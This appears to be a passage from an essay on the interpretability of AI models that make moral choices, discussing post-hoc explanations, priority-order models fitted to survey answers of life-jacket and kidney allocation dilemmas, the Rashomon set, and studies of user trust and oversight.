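Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and others rely on them anyway. The paper cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI system also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced its output. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, draws on how people explain human actions and also thinks it is broadly right to prefer intelligible explanations to complete ones.

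*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a new predictor from a black box's post-hoc explanations alone and tests how well it predicts. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the black box scored 0.917, a readable additive model 0.900 and the predictor built from explanations 0.895. The paper concludes that a black box with explanations works well, because users keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what the readable model would have shown them. It also acknowledges the obvious objection that a predictor built from unfaithful explanations could score well for the wrong reasons.

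These replies are strongest where a black box is clearly more accurate, or where no good readable model exists, as with many medical images. Surveys like the life jacket study have so far given little reason to accept a black box.

### The model, the person and the justification

Suppose Carla, from the first example, and a man named Jonas both need the jacket. Carla is 34, has three dependents, and is in great health. Jonas is 60, has no dependents, and has moderate health problems. A computer that compares age first, then dependents, then health picks Carla because she is younger.

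This fully explains the computer's output. Anyone can check it and work out what would have changed the result. Jonas would have won if he had been younger than Carla, whatever his health.

Suppose the computer learned this order from a participant who also chose Carla. "Because she is younger" explains the participant's choice only if the participant put age first. Someone who added up points would have chosen Carla too, and so would someone who cared about how many years each person had left, which age only roughly predicts.

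In this case the participant is the black box, and the priority order is the post-hoc explanation. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that such explanations approximate a system's outputs, not its reasoning. The same is true of a priority order fitted to someone's answers. Rudin worried about explanations that match only 90% of outputs, and the best-fitting orders in the life jacket survey matched 79.8% of the answers. A designer can therefore follow Rudin's advice about the computer and still, when describing the participant, make the mistake Rudin warns against.

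Neither kind of explanation shows that Carla should have got the jacket. An order that puts high income first explains its outputs just as clearly, but doesn't show that income should count.

Hatherley and colleagues agree that explaining an output doesn't justify accepting it, and point out that this is true of explanations in general. They suggest that doctors combine post-hoc explanations with information about who designed a system, how they designed it, and how reliable it is. For a priority order, this would include who answered the survey and who chose the features. Such information may give people reason to trust the procedure. But the fact that most participants put age first supports doing the same only if the hospital ought to follow the public's priorities, which is itself a moral claim.

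Readability still helps people find which parts of a model need justifying. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, treat it as a debugging tool. Their rough scale runs from black boxes, through post-hoc explanations and a formal understanding of how the system learns, to an intuitive explanation of every parameter and decision. A plain priority order meets the top standard. A committee that finds income ranked second can remove it, but the model doesn't show whether income belongs there.

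Some researchers instead call a model interpretable when specialists can trace its behavior to its internal components. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts Moral Machine choices with 77% accuracy. The researchers traced its bias against criminals to a single component, which they suggest adjusting. This helps specialists, but a patient could not read the network's rule or apply it by hand.

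### Thirty answers and a thousand orders

Carla is ahead of Jonas on all three features, so she wins under all six orders of those features. In two of the orders she wins because she is younger, in two because she has dependents and in two because she is healthier. If a participant had answered only one-sided questions like this, all six orders would fit their answers perfectly, and the explanation Jonas received would depend on which order the researcher happened to use.

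Real surveys include harder comparisons, but these mostly reveal which features a participant ranks highest. For the earlier participant who puts age first and dependents second, fewer than two of the 30 comparisons depend on the other five features, whose order and preferred values can be combined in 5! × 2⁵ = 3,840 ways.

If one comparison is left, exactly half of these arrangements (1,920) predict it correctly, because reversing every direction turns a wrong prediction into a right one. If two are left, about 960 get both right on average. So even with the top two features settled, around a thousand of the 645,120 candidates would fit the answers equally well. When two passengers tie on age and dependents, two of these orders might select the same woman, one because she is healthier and the other because she is poorer.

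Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. A large set is good news, in Rudin's view, because it probably contains at least one readable model, and experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. Choosing a model this way is reasonable when the aim is to predict reoffending. It is more troubling when the model is supposed to describe someone's values, because the researcher who picks the model also picks which principle to attribute to that person.

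Rudin also notes that a small change in the data or the algorithm can produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. Lex Learning draws features at random, so running it again on the same answers could have the same effect.

Hatherley and colleagues use Anders Søgaard's distinction between inference opacity, where experts can't say why an input leads to an output, and training opacity, where they can't say why training produced the model's parameters. A priority order has no inference opacity. But if a random draw settled a tie among a thousand orders, chance may be the only explanation for why health comes third.

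The model voting method of Yaman and colleagues avoids picking one order, and it predicted better than a greedy method in their error-free simulations. But it gives no single reason for a choice. All six orders would vote for Carla, and the most a researcher could report is that age decides the choice in a third of them.

To explain a person's priorities, I think it would be better to report only what the best-fitting orders have in common. If they all put age above income but differ on everything else, the researcher can report that priority and leave the rest open. An exhaustive search already scores every order, so this would take almost no extra work.

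### The case of participant P4

Different types of readable model can also describe the same person differently. Cousins and colleagues give the example of P4, who chose between kidney patients described by dependents, years of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. They fitted P4's choices with logistic regression, a decision tree and a two-stage model, which scores each feature value and then adds up the scores. The table shows which patterns the researchers could read from each model.

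| Pattern in P4's choices | Two-stage model | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents and drinking matter most | yes | yes | yes |
| Past crimes hardly matter | yes | yes | no |
| Years gained matter only if the patient has no dependents | yes | no | yes |
| Having one dependent rather than none matters much more than having two rather than one | yes | no | yes |
| Drinking and years gained sometimes count only past a threshold | yes | no | no |
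| **Test accuracy** | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The two-stage model was clearly more accurate than the decision tree. Its lead over logistic regression was only two points, while each model's accuracy varied by four or five points between splits of the data. So accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer the two-stage model to logistic regression. Logistic regression also provides no evidence against the thresholds, because a plain weighted sum can't represent them.

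A plain priority order, which the researchers did not fit, would also miss the exception for patients without dependents, because it can't make a feature matter only in some cases.

Under the two-stage account, if two patients each have two dependents, a transplant that adds 20 years of life counts no more than one that adds five. P4 might endorse this or be surprised by it, so asking would be a useful test. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies still need to check how well people understand and trust these models.

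One of their simulated decision-makers offers a partial check because its rule is known. It gave a patient one point for gaining more years than the other patient, one for having any dependents and one for having waited more than six years. Random noise then affected the choice. The two-stage model predicted 76% of choices, logistic regression 74% and the decision tree 68%, the same gaps as for P4. Only the two-stage model clearly showed the thresholds for dependents and waiting time. This makes its account of P4 more credible, but the researchers had built the simulated rule around the kind of threshold the model was designed to find.

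### Can people understand and correct these models?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether readable models help their users. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of features. Everyone saw the same predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

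People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. For unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, the model predicted prices that were far too high.

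The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the unusual features. When they added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights also corrected mistakes better when they had made their own estimate before seeing the model.

A hospital could use both ideas by asking staff to judge a case before they see the rule's verdict, and by flagging unusual patients. But an apartment's sale price shows when the model is wrong. A moral dilemma has no such check, so people have to decide for themselves whether a surprising verdict is a mistake.

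People can also correct a model while it is learning about them. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this with 450 participants who answered moral dilemmas. A language model first suggested reasons for choosing each option in a large set of dilemmas, and the method condensed these into ten named dimensions, such as privacy. After each choice, participants saw what the preference model would infer from it, for example how much they liked actions that preserve privacy. They could then accept, remove or change the inference, and their edits shifted the model's weights towards their own account.

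Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of held-back choices, and the edits improved them further. Participants also liked the resulting descriptions of their preferences better and rated the predictions as more accurate. The improvement on held-back choices matters most, because people might approve of a flattering description that doesn't fit their behaviour.

The model was a weighted sum, but the idea would suit priority orders well. A researcher could ask a participant, "You seem to put age before dependents. Is that right?" The answer could help the researcher choose among the thousand orders that fit equally well. A yes would not prove that the participant had used the rule, since people's reports of their own priorities predicted their choices poorly in the life jacket survey.

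### What people expect from an AI that makes moral decisions

In the kidney interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 13 of 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with substantial human oversight. One participant worried that an AI system would not think like a human and might rank the priorities differently. A system that made the same choices as this person could still fail to satisfy them if it reached those choices differently.

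Keswani and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Lima and colleagues, which found that people expect AI to justify its moral decisions to the same extent as humans. By that standard, "age comes first in the model" is an incomplete answer, because a doctor who said only "I always choose the younger patient" would still have to explain why.

Giving reasons can also make people more willing to accept a verdict, whether or not the reasons are good. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people did, while recommendations without reasoning had less effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and the advice influenced them even when it came without an argument.

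The two studies differ on how much the reasoning adds. But in the second, some participants received advice supporting the sacrifice and others received advice opposing it, so the advice's influence doesn't show that it was right. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat patients' acceptance of an explanation as evidence that its priority order is fair.

People may be more comfortable if humans set the rules and AI checks whether others follow them. In an experiment with 302 participants, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found that preference for AI was stronger for checking moral compliance (average rating 46.9) than for making moral decisions (34.5). Participants in the compliance group were also more likely to mention that AI has no ulterior motives (35% against 18%). A published priority order would suit this role, because a computer can easily check whether a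 doctor's choice followed it and flag exceptions for someone to review.
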